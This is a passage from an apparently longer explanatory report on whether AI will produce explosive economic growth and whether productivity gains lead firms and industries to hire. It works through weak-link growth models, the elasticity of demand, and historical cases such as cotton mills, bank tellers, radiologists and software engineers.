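Very fast growth may not require full automation. Epoch AI has built a model called GATE, which calculates how much investment in AI would be worthwhile for the world, how much work the AI could then do, and how fast output would grow. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. They then made more pessimistic assumptions, in which investors are unsure how much work AI could ever do, AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, and people who lose work to AI never move to other tasks. Growth was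 still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

GATE's numbers are nonetheless poor forecasts. With its standard settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity, or the model omits costs and delays that investors know about. It leaves out the years that firms take to adopt a technology, and it doesn't separately model the robots that physical work would require.

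### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The main objection to explosive growth goes back to Baumol's cost disease. The American economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did when it was written. Factories produce more per hour every decade and raise their wages, so concert halls have to raise wages too, or their musicians would leave for better-paid work. Concerts therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity hardly improves.

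The effect on growth can be seen in an economy of 100 workers who produce only software and care, where people always want one unit of each together. At first, 50 workers make 50 units of software and the other 50 provide 50 units of care. If software workers become twice as productive, some can move to care, and the economy produces about 67 units of each, a third more than before. The next three doublings raise output by 20, then 11, then 6 percent. However productive software workers become, output can never exceed 100 units of each, because that is all the care 100 workers can provide.

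In 2018, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included this effect in a model of AI. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything, but automating research could make growth explosive.

Economists call tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because record cold had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. The quality of its other parts could not make up for the seals. Computers offer some evidence that whole economies work in a similar way. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a phone now has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers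 has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3 percent. Computing power became so plentiful that more of it was worth little without more people and other inputs.

### When a tenth of the work becomes free

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. In the example of software and care, the elasticity is zero because more of one can't make up for less of the other. If it is one or higher, an unlimited supply of a single task could make output infinite. Economists who worry about weak links assume a value between zero and one.

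Take an elasticity of one half, and suppose AI makes tasks that now account for a tenth of all spending completely free. At this elasticity, output depends on the tasks in a simple way:

1 ÷ output = 0.1 ÷ (amount of AI's tasks) + 0.9 ÷ (amount of all other tasks)

All amounts, including output, are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. When the amount of AI's tasks becomes unlimited, the first term on the right falls to zero. If the amount of all other tasks stays at 1, output rises to 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, a gain of 11 percent.

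But the tenth of people and equipment that used to do AI's tasks is now free. If they all move to the other tasks, the amount of those tasks done rises from 1 to 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11. Output is then 1.11 ÷ 0.9 = 1.23, a gain of about 23 percent. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth, which then falls back to its old rate unless AI takes on further tasks.

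The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other shares of spending and other elasticities. The first figure in each cell is the gain if nobody moves, and the second is the gain if all the freed people and equipment move.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% / 3% | 2% / 4% | 3% / 5% |
| 10% | 5% / 16% | 11% / 23% | 17% / 30% |
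| One third | 19% / 78% | 50% / 125% | 84% / 176% |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that making it free and unlimited would make Americans at most a few percent richer. They also consider AI doing half of all paid work for free, which they use to represent all office and other mental work. Half of all labour income is about a third of the economy, and output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

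That last figure assumes that the office workers do no other work after AI replaces them. If they moved to the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by 78 percent, or about 4 points of extra growth a year over 15 years. The true gain would probably be between the two figures, because retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, and some accountants would never make the switch. Much of AI's effect on growth therefore depends on whether the people it replaces find other useful work, which is step 4 of the thesis.

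The table also helps explain why GATE's results are so high. Its standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. Economists have measured how easily equipment replaces labour, which should be somewhat easier than replacing one task with another. Their estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.7. GATE's value is therefore near the top of the plausible range, while 0.3 is cautious but not extreme.

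### From one-time gains to continuing automation

AI will keep automating new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti also model an economy where machines take over more tasks every year, including research tasks, and automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. They base the model on US history. Since 1950, machines have taken over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth.

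These historical figures are uncertain because they depend on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti used it to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures that they regard as extremes, and they expect something in between. If automation continues as it has in the economy as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In a newer version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast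 case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Weak links do not rule out double-digit growth, but they delay it until machines have taken over most of the work that holds back the rest of the economy. Even a permanent bottleneck limits how rich an economy can become more than how fast it grows on the way. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, if everything but 5 percent of today's spending became free, output would be 3.6 times as high if no workers changed jobs and about 70 times as high if they all moved into the remaining work. An economy could grow very fast for decades before reaching such a limit.

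### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and they describe themselves as extremely bullish on what AI will be able to do. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five things would all have to be true at once.

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy. Driverless cars suggest how long this can take. Jones notes that they are still spreading more than 20 years after a US defence agency held its 2005 race for them.
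2. People go on spending a lot on what AI automates. They may instead spend their extra income on things that stay scarce, such as land, or on work that is too messy for machines. In Ghosts of Electricity's *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to services that people value because a human provides them.
3. Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it. If AI takes away the incomes of many customers, demand could be too weak.
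4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain. Jones warns that weak links make such attacks more dangerous, since damage to one essential system can stop many others.
5. AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 8 percent. But they aren't independent. An AI good enough to automate research would also be good at working out how to automate other jobs, so the first condition is more likely if the fifth holds.

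The fifth condition may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu derive explosive growth from cheap machine workers without any technical progress. A cyberattack would have to be extraordinarily destructive, or happen repeatedly, to keep growth below 10 percent a year in an economy that would otherwise grow 20 percent. The first two conditions are the strongest part of the case. They restate the weak-link argument and do not depend on AI being worse than its makers expect.

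Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they insist that this is not a forecast. Anthropic's research institute is not much bolder. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 percent only in the most extreme of three scenarios. The 4 to 5 percent figure rests partly on the feeling that being twice as rich in 15 years is already a lot. Such feelings are a poor guide because they come from what people have lived through. Few people in China in 1980 would have believed how rich the country would be thirty years later. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth published in Asterisk, Besiroglu makes the related point that many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. However, those countries could copy factories and methods from elsewhere,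 which the richest economies cannot do because no country is ahead of them.

Moll has also bet money on slower growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that peak, a rebound from a deep recession does not count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, fast growth is a good bet for anyone who thinks its chance is above 20 percent.

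The bet is a weak test of the 4 to 5 percent baseline, since Moll would also win if growth reached 12 percent every year. The odds also may not exactly reflect the bettors' beliefs. If MacAskill's side wins, everyone will probably be much richer and the winnings will matter less, so his side might have wanted better odds than their beliefs alone would justify.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

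Critics of the weak-link models argue that AI will remove the bottlenecks sooner than history suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that firms would aim their research at whatever task was holding them back, because improving that task would earn the most. If elderly care were scarce and expensive, for example, more engineers would work on machines that help with it.

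This would speed up growth, but it is unclear by how much. Inventors have always had a reason to work on bottlenecks, so the historical rates Jones and Tonetti use already include some of this effect. The objection would change their results much only if AI made the remaining problems easier to solve than before. The essay acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do some work for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that robots able to do general physical work will arrive around 2030, so AI will outperform people by about then at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. It predicts that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. With few tasks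 left that need people, it would hardly matter how strongly those tasks hold back the rest of the economy. Energy and other physical inputs would limit growth instead.

If such robots arrived on time and at a low price, the weak-link argument would be far less convincing. But the prediction is based mainly on how fast AI has improved at mental tasks, and on the assumption that physical tasks will follow the same trend. Software can reach millions of users within days of its release, while companies have to build robots one at a time, in factories they may not have yet, from parts that other industries also want.

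The strongest reply is that AI may automate research itself. Benjamin Jones argues in *AI in Research & Development* that this could be AI's most important economic effect, because new ideas drive long-run increases in income. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti name Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek among the economists who have shown that growth could explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

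Research has bottlenecks too. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies' research is limited by computing power for experiments rather than by the number of researchers. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the team's work about five times faster. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, they would have to wait for the same chips. They could still make progress by choosing better experiments and writing more efficient software, so the shortage would slow the acceleration of research rather than prevent it. In other fields, researchers may have to wait for clinical trials or for crops to grow.

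The two sides disagree about whether β stays high enough to keep β + r above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu's basic model holds β constant, which assumes that scarce inputs take the same share of spending however much machines produce. With weak links, that share grows as everything else becomes cheaper, and β falls. Explosive growth then slows once scarce inputs take more than about a third of spending. It continues only if AI removes new bottlenecks as fast as the old ones take up a larger share of the economy. Nobody has measured whether AI can do this, and the record of earlier machines is weak evidence because none of them could do research.

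### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* provides the best information on what economists as a group believe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, including Nobel laureates and specialists in AI and technological change. They also surveyed 52 experts on the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

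Participants first estimated how likely different levels of AI progress were by 2030. On average, economists gave a 47 percent chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and robots can do basic jobs around the house. They gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave the remaining 39 percent to slower progress.

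Economists nevertheless expected growth to stay close to its usual path. Their typical forecast for 2050 was 2.5 percent a year, or 3.5 percent if the rapid scenario came true. The extra percentage point would make the US economy 25 percent larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Much like Moll and Imas, they argued that firms take decades to reorganize around a new technology, power plants and data centres take years to build, and human work remains a bottleneck in some industries. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain.

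The 3.5 percent forecast is hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, in which robots do nearly all industrial and household work faster than people. Such robots would remove many of the weak links that economists cite, and in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth passes 6 percent as early as 2030. Economists thought there was an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent in the rapid scenario. That leaves at most a small chance of the double-digit growth that standard models predict when machines can do nearly all work. Some economists may have doubted that firms would use such machines widely, or expected war or social collapse, which several mentioned. Others may have stayed close to the growth rates they knew.

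Economists and AI experts had similar expectations for the technology. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61 percent, and AI experts gave them 62 percent. This fits the suggestion in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) that the two groups disagree about growth because they start from different beliefs, not because they expect different capabilities from AI.

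The same economists were much less cautious about jobs. In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were in the labour force. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected this to fall to 59.1 percent by 2030 and 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Even without assuming rapid progress, they expected 58 percent by 2050, while the US Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2 percent. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75 percent of the country's wealth by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

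## When higher productivity makes a firm or industry hire

Economists who expect both faster growth and fewer people in work doubt the later steps of the thesis, starting with step 3, which says that firms that become more productive sell more and hire. Whether these firms hire depends mostly on how much more their customers buy. Nvidia, for example, could double its staff only because its sales grew faster than its output per employee.

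### The elasticity condition

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), James Bessen of Boston University uses it to work out when better technology adds jobs to an industry. For a productivity gain of 50 percent, the reasoning has four steps.

1. Each worker produces 1.5 times as much, so a unit of output takes two-thirds as much labour. If wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, the cost per unit falls by a third.
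2. Competition forces firms to cut their prices by a third as well.
3. Customers buy more. If the elasticity is ε, and stays the same as the price falls, sales become 1.5^ε times as large.
4. Employment equals sales divided by output per worker, so it becomes 1.5^ε ÷ 1.5 times as large.

For a productivity gain of any size, with A standing for new output per worker divided by old, the result is

employment after ÷ employment before = A^(ε − 1)

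The middle column of the table applies this formula to the 50 percent gain. The right-hand column shows what happens if firms keep part of the saving.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if price falls in line with cost | Change in jobs if firms pass on half the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −26% |
| 1 | 0 | −18% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −10% |
| 2 | +50% | 0 |
| 3 | +125% | +22% |

If firms pass productivity gains on fully as lower prices, an industry adds jobs when its price elasticity of demand is above one and loses them when it is below one. At an elasticity of 2, for example, doubling productivity would double employment. Faster progress makes either effect larger, so Bessen rejects the common view that AI will destroy jobs simply because it improves quickly.

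Huang's argument that higher productivity leads to revenue growth and "therefore more hiring" holds in this simple case, where firms make no profit and have no costs except wages. All revenue goes to workers, so if revenue rises and wages stay the same, employment must rise.

### When firms keep part of the saving

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as a lower price. If firms cut prices by only half a percent for each percent they save on costs, the 50 percent productivity gain lowers costs by 33 percent and prices by 18 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 36 percent more and revenue rises by 11 percent, but firms need 10 percent fewer workers. The rest of the saving becomes profit, which is now about 18 cents of every dollar of sales.

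Revenue has grown but jobs have disappeared, so the second half of Huang's chain has failed. An industry now adds jobs only if the share of the cost saving that firms pass on in lower prices, multiplied by the price elasticity of demand, exceeds one. If firms pass on half the saving, the elasticity must be above two.

A withdrawal from a cash machine cost a bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for one from a human teller, and the bank could lower its fees or keep the difference (Oks 2026, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*). A firm with many rivals usually has to pass on most of what it saves, but the only hospital in a town does not. When a firm keeps the savings, its owners may spend or invest the extra profit in ways that create jobs in other industries, which step 4 covers.

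Costs other than labour have a similar effect. If wages are half of an industry's costs and nothing else gets cheaper, a 50 percent gain in labour productivity lowers total cost by only a sixth. Even if firms pass on the whole saving, the elasticity must be above 2.2 for employment to grow. Firms also pay for the AI, which reduces the saving further.

The formula also assumes that each unit of output still takes some human work. If machines do all of it, higher sales create no jobs. Bessen argues this has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. In 2018 he expected AI to automate only some of the tasks in most jobs over the next 10 to 20 years. The formula's assumption is weaker now that AI can complete two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably by itself.

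### The Jevons paradox

An elasticity above one means that when people use something more efficiently, they use more of it in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain was burning more coal even though its steam engines needed less coal for the same work. Efficient engines made steam power cheap enough for many more mines, mills and railways to use.

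Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies the paradox to AI. He argues that AI will make legal, consulting and financial services cheaper and that more people will work in those fields, according to Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*.

The example of coal can't show that cheaper professional services will lead to more hiring, because greater efficiency raises total use only where demand is elastic enough, and demand for some services is more elastic than for others. Many people with a legal problem never see a lawyer because they can't afford one, so cheaper advice could bring in a lot of new clients. But a company that the law requires to have one audit a year won't buy more because audits have become cheaper. Even where demand grows, an AI system may be able to serve the extra clients without a lawyer, whereas an efficient steam engine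 still burned coal for every extra hour it ran.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, yet the mills took on more workers because consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), power looms alone removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth.

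Employment later collapsed. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth still had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Over the same period, steelmakers went from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

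Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth was expensive, most families bought only the clothes they needed. As it got cheaper, they bought a second set, and then curtains. Once they had nearly all the cloth they wanted, lower prices increased sales only slightly, but the mills kept getting more productive and needed fewer workers each year. Bessen estimates how far the elasticity of demand fell in each industry.

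| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 10 percent price cut would have doubled car sales at the 1910 elasticity, but halving the price of cotton cloth would have raised its sales by little more than 1 percent at the 1995 elasticity.

Bessen's model fits the history very closely, but the exact numbers are uncertain because productivity and income both rose for most of the period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of low prices from that of higher incomes. All three industries also became enormous, whereas products that never found a mass market might show no period of job growth. The general pattern is more reliable, since it is hard to explain rising employment in an industry with rapidly rising productivity unless demand grew even faster.

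If the same pattern holds for AI, its effect on an industry's jobs depends on how much unmet demand is left. Legal advice and custom software probably resemble cotton in the early nineteenth century, because many people and small firms go without them. But AI could use up that demand much faster than the cotton mills did. If it raised output per hour in a service by 20 percent a year, the industry would match the mills' 30-fold gain in about 19 years instead of a century. An industry could then hire for several years and start cutting jobs while the people it hired were still early in their careers. Bessen limits his forecast to 10 or 20 years, partly because markets may become saturated after that.

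### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bessen also popularized the best-known modern case of automation that did not destroy jobs. American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and rapidly increased their use from the mid-1990s. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches grew 43 percent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

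With 35 percent fewer tellers in each branch and 43 percent more branches, banks had about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches than before, which is a less cheerful result than the story usually suggests. Oks quotes the economist David Autor, who points out that deregulation, as well as the machines, allowed banks to open more branches. Without deregulation, the number of urban tellers would probably have fallen further.

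Nationally, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, says it was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare.

The number of tellers fell steeply after 2010. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which draws on a US government survey, shows 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 163,000 in 2023 and 183,000 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page puts the 2025 total, including part-time jobs, at 339,200 and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* estimates a smaller decline of nearly 30 percent since 2010, but also finds that job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds.

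Oks and Schickling both attribute the decline to mobile banking. Cash machines did part of a teller's work within existing branches, but banking apps removed most customers' reason to visit a branch. The share of customers who said they banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent by 2025. The number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2009.

The elasticity formula leaves out this kind of change. Bessen notes that his model applies only if a product has no close substitute, or if the price of the substitute changes little. Once people could bank on their phones almost for free, making branches a little cheaper no longer kept them open. AI could affect other work in both ways. A tax adviser who prepares returns faster with AI can charge less and may win more clients. But if people can get equally good answers directly from a chatbot, they may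 stop hiring tax advisers, however productive the advisers have become.

Schickling thinks AI is still in the "ATM phase" because most firms use it for separate tasks and have not reorganized around it. This is a reasonable description of most firms in 2026. The phase lasted about thirty years for bank tellers, but workers can't tell from the description how long it will last with AI.

### Radiologists

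Huang's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, or ten at most. The number of radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 percent, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 percent to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

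*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts that the number of US radiologists will be 26 to 40 percent higher in 2055 than in 2023, depending on how many training places hospitals add. The forecast is based on past trends in how many doctors enter and leave the profession, so it cannot predict how better AI would affect that number.

Hinton's forecast was clearly wrong, but that does not prove Huang's explanation. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Huang says AI lets hospitals treat more of the patients on their waiting lists, so they need more radiologists and nurses. But Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 investigation which estimated that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of those who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success. AI can therefore explain only a small part of the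 demand. An ageing population and wider health insurance are more likely causes.

Rules protect radiologists' jobs as well. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. As long as those rules last, more scans mean more work for radiologists, even if the software is excellent.

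Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s provides better evidence that demand for scans is elastic. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. In departments that switched, the typical wait for X-ray results fell from 76 to 38 hours for emergency patients who had been sent home. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Patients benefited mostly from shorter waits rather than lower prices. Scanners also became faster during those years, so the switch from film doesn't explain the whole increase in scans.

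Demand would need to respond similarly to AI. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing other work. If AI did all the interpreting, each radiologist could handle about 56 percent more scans, and the number of scans would have to rise by as much to keep everyone employed. For radiologists who spend 70 percent of their day on images, the number of scans would have to more than triple. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so demand could absorb a gradual improvement in AI more easily than a sudden one.

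Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Mike Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has roughly 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. This fits Huang's argument that scans create work for other staff. But Jones also warns that AI may be taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from.

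### Software engineers

Software engineering is a better test of the thesis because most programmers already use AI, and no law requires a human to sign off on each program. At a conference in 2026, Huang said that AI was increasing the number of software engineers, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Ma writes that figures from the job site Indeed also show rising demand for software engineers in 2026.

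TechRadar reports that vacancies for senior and specialized engineers rose in 2025 while junior positions fell sharply. Total demand can rise, then, while beginners find it much harder to get a job. More vacancies also do not necessarily mean more engineers in work. Software companies had cut back heavily after their hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so part of the rise in 2026 may be a recovery that would have happened anyway. Some of the new jobs also come from building AI, which investors are funding on a huge scale, so they don't show that firms that only use AI will hire more engineers.

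Huang argues that critics wrongly treat demand for code as fixed. If the world now writes a billion lines a day, he says, it needs a trillion. But if AI made each engineer a thousand times as productive at writing code, that thousandfold increase would require the same number of engineers. Engineering employment would grow only if demand rose faster than output per engineer, and a huge backlog of ideas does not guarantee that.

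For now, a much smaller increase in demand might be enough to keep engineers employed. If writing code is 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software, as estimated earlier, an AI that did all of it instantly would raise output per engineer by a third to a half. Demand for software could well grow by that much in a few years. But AI agents also test programs, find faults and plan changes, and the necessary increase in demand rises quickly as agents take over more of the job.

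Software companies also face a risk like the one banking apps posed to branches. Ma notes that investors have sold software shares because they fear customers will use AI to build their own programs. Demand for software would grow in that case, but the companies that now sell it could lose sales and staff. Whether engineers as a group lost work would depend on how many the customers hired.

### Studies of firms that adopted AI

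In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Philippe Aghion, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel summarize their study comparing French firms that did and did not use AI between 2018 and 2020. Firms that adopted AI tended to increase sales and total employment. Employment tended to grow even in jobs often considered easy to automate, such as accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work. The purpose of the AI mattered more than the type of job. Firms that used it for digital security added staff, while those that used it for administration tended to cut a few jobs.

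Tania Babina and her colleagues found a similar pattern among American firms in the 2010s. Firms that hired more people with AI skills grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by bringing out new products. The elasticity formula is less relevant here because it describes an existing product becoming cheaper. A firm with a new product can sell more and hire even if customers want no more of its old one.

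Both studies cover the years before ChatGPT, when firms mostly used AI for narrow tasks such as prediction. Evidence on generative AI is more mixed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that by 2024 chatbots had not significantly changed workers' earnings or recorded hours. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found that American firms adopting generative AI cut back on junior hiring compared with other firms but continued to add senior staff.

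Firms that use AI may add workers by taking customers from their rivals, so even a clear rise in their employment would not establish that AI creates jobs overall. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and sell 100 units. One adopts AI, raises output per worker by 50 percent and cuts its price. It now sells 165 units with 110 workers, while its rival sells 45 units with 45 workers. The firm with AI has hired ten people, but the two firms' combined employment has fallen from 200 to 155. A researcher who compared them would find that the adopter grew, and could wrongly conclude that AI had raised total employment.

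Aghion and his colleagues think the main risk for workers is losing their jobs to workers at other firms that use AI. But they argue that higher productivity creates more demand for labour than automation removes. Their comparison of firms supports this claim for firms that adopted AI, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the economy.

Another difficulty is that firms may adopt AI because they are already growing. A chain that plans to open ten shops has more reason to buy scheduling software than one that plans to close ten, and more money to pay for it. In the French data, firms with AI were much larger and more productive than those without. Some of the adopters might have hired just as many people without AI.

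Researchers can avoid part of the first problem by studying whole industries, since sales that one firm takes from another cancel out. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) did this for computers. Between 1984 and 2007, manufacturing industries that used computers more lost significantly more jobs, while in other industries greater computer use was associated with a slight increase in jobs. This fits the argument that demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation. But the findings give only weak support to Huang, because the increase outside manufacturing was small and computers at the time could do far less of an office job than AI can now.

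Aghion and his colleagues also argue that a country that slows the adoption of AI would lose jobs, because foreign competitors would take sales from its firms. That could be true of France, especially in industries that export a lot. But countries cannot all gain jobs by taking sales from one another, so this is no reason to expect more jobs once firms everywhere have adopted AI.

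## How an economy replaces the jobs that machines take

When one industry cuts jobs, total employment falls only if the rest of the economy takes on fewer people than the industry let go. Step 4 of the thesis is that other employers will make up the loss. They did so for American farm workers, even though the share of the workforce producing food fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Whether this will happen again with AI depends on what created the replacement jobs and whether AI can do those jobs too.

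### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The amount of work in an economy depends on what people want and can afford. If machines halve the price of furniture, households have money left over for other things, and someone has to produce those. People who fear automation sometimes assume instead that the amount of work is fixed, so a machine that does part of it leaves less for everyone else. The British economist David Schloss mocked this idea in 1891 as the "theory of the Lump of Labour", and economists now call it the lump-of-labour fallacy.

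The fallacy is a bad argument for job losses, but rejecting it doesn't prove that jobs will be plentiful. The usual argument for plentiful jobs is that productivity makes people richer and their wants have no limit, so there will always be more work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that demand for labour rises in proportion to productivity only if workers' share of income stays constant. If machines can do a growing number of tasks more cheaply than people, the economy can get more work done while people do less of it. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1983. Farms still had plenty of work after the tractor arrived, but they no longer needed horses to do it.

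The amount of work isn't fixed, but it is still uncertain whether people or machines will do the new work and what that work will pay.

### Five ways to make up for lost jobs

Economists call the forces that replace lost jobs "compensation mechanisms". They knew of most of them by the early nineteenth century, and each works only under certain conditions.

Lower prices can create jobs elsewhere. Suppose AI cuts a family's insurance bill from $100 to $70 a month and the family spends the other $30 on restaurant meals. Restaurants then need more cooks and waiters. These jobs appear only if the insurer passes on its saving and the family spends it on something that takes more workers to produce. Spending the $30 on a software subscription would create very few jobs.

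If the insurer keeps the $30 as profit, its owners can invest it. Building a clinic or a data centre creates work for builders, but once open, the clinic employs nurses and the data centre employs only a small number of technicians. The owners will invest only if they expect enough customers to make it worthwhile.

Building the machines that replace workers creates jobs, but a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. If a $100,000 machine replaces $150,000 of wages over its life, workers as a group lose at least $50,000, even if the whole price goes to the people who built it. The new jobs come first, because firms build machines before they use them, so a construction boom can hide later losses.

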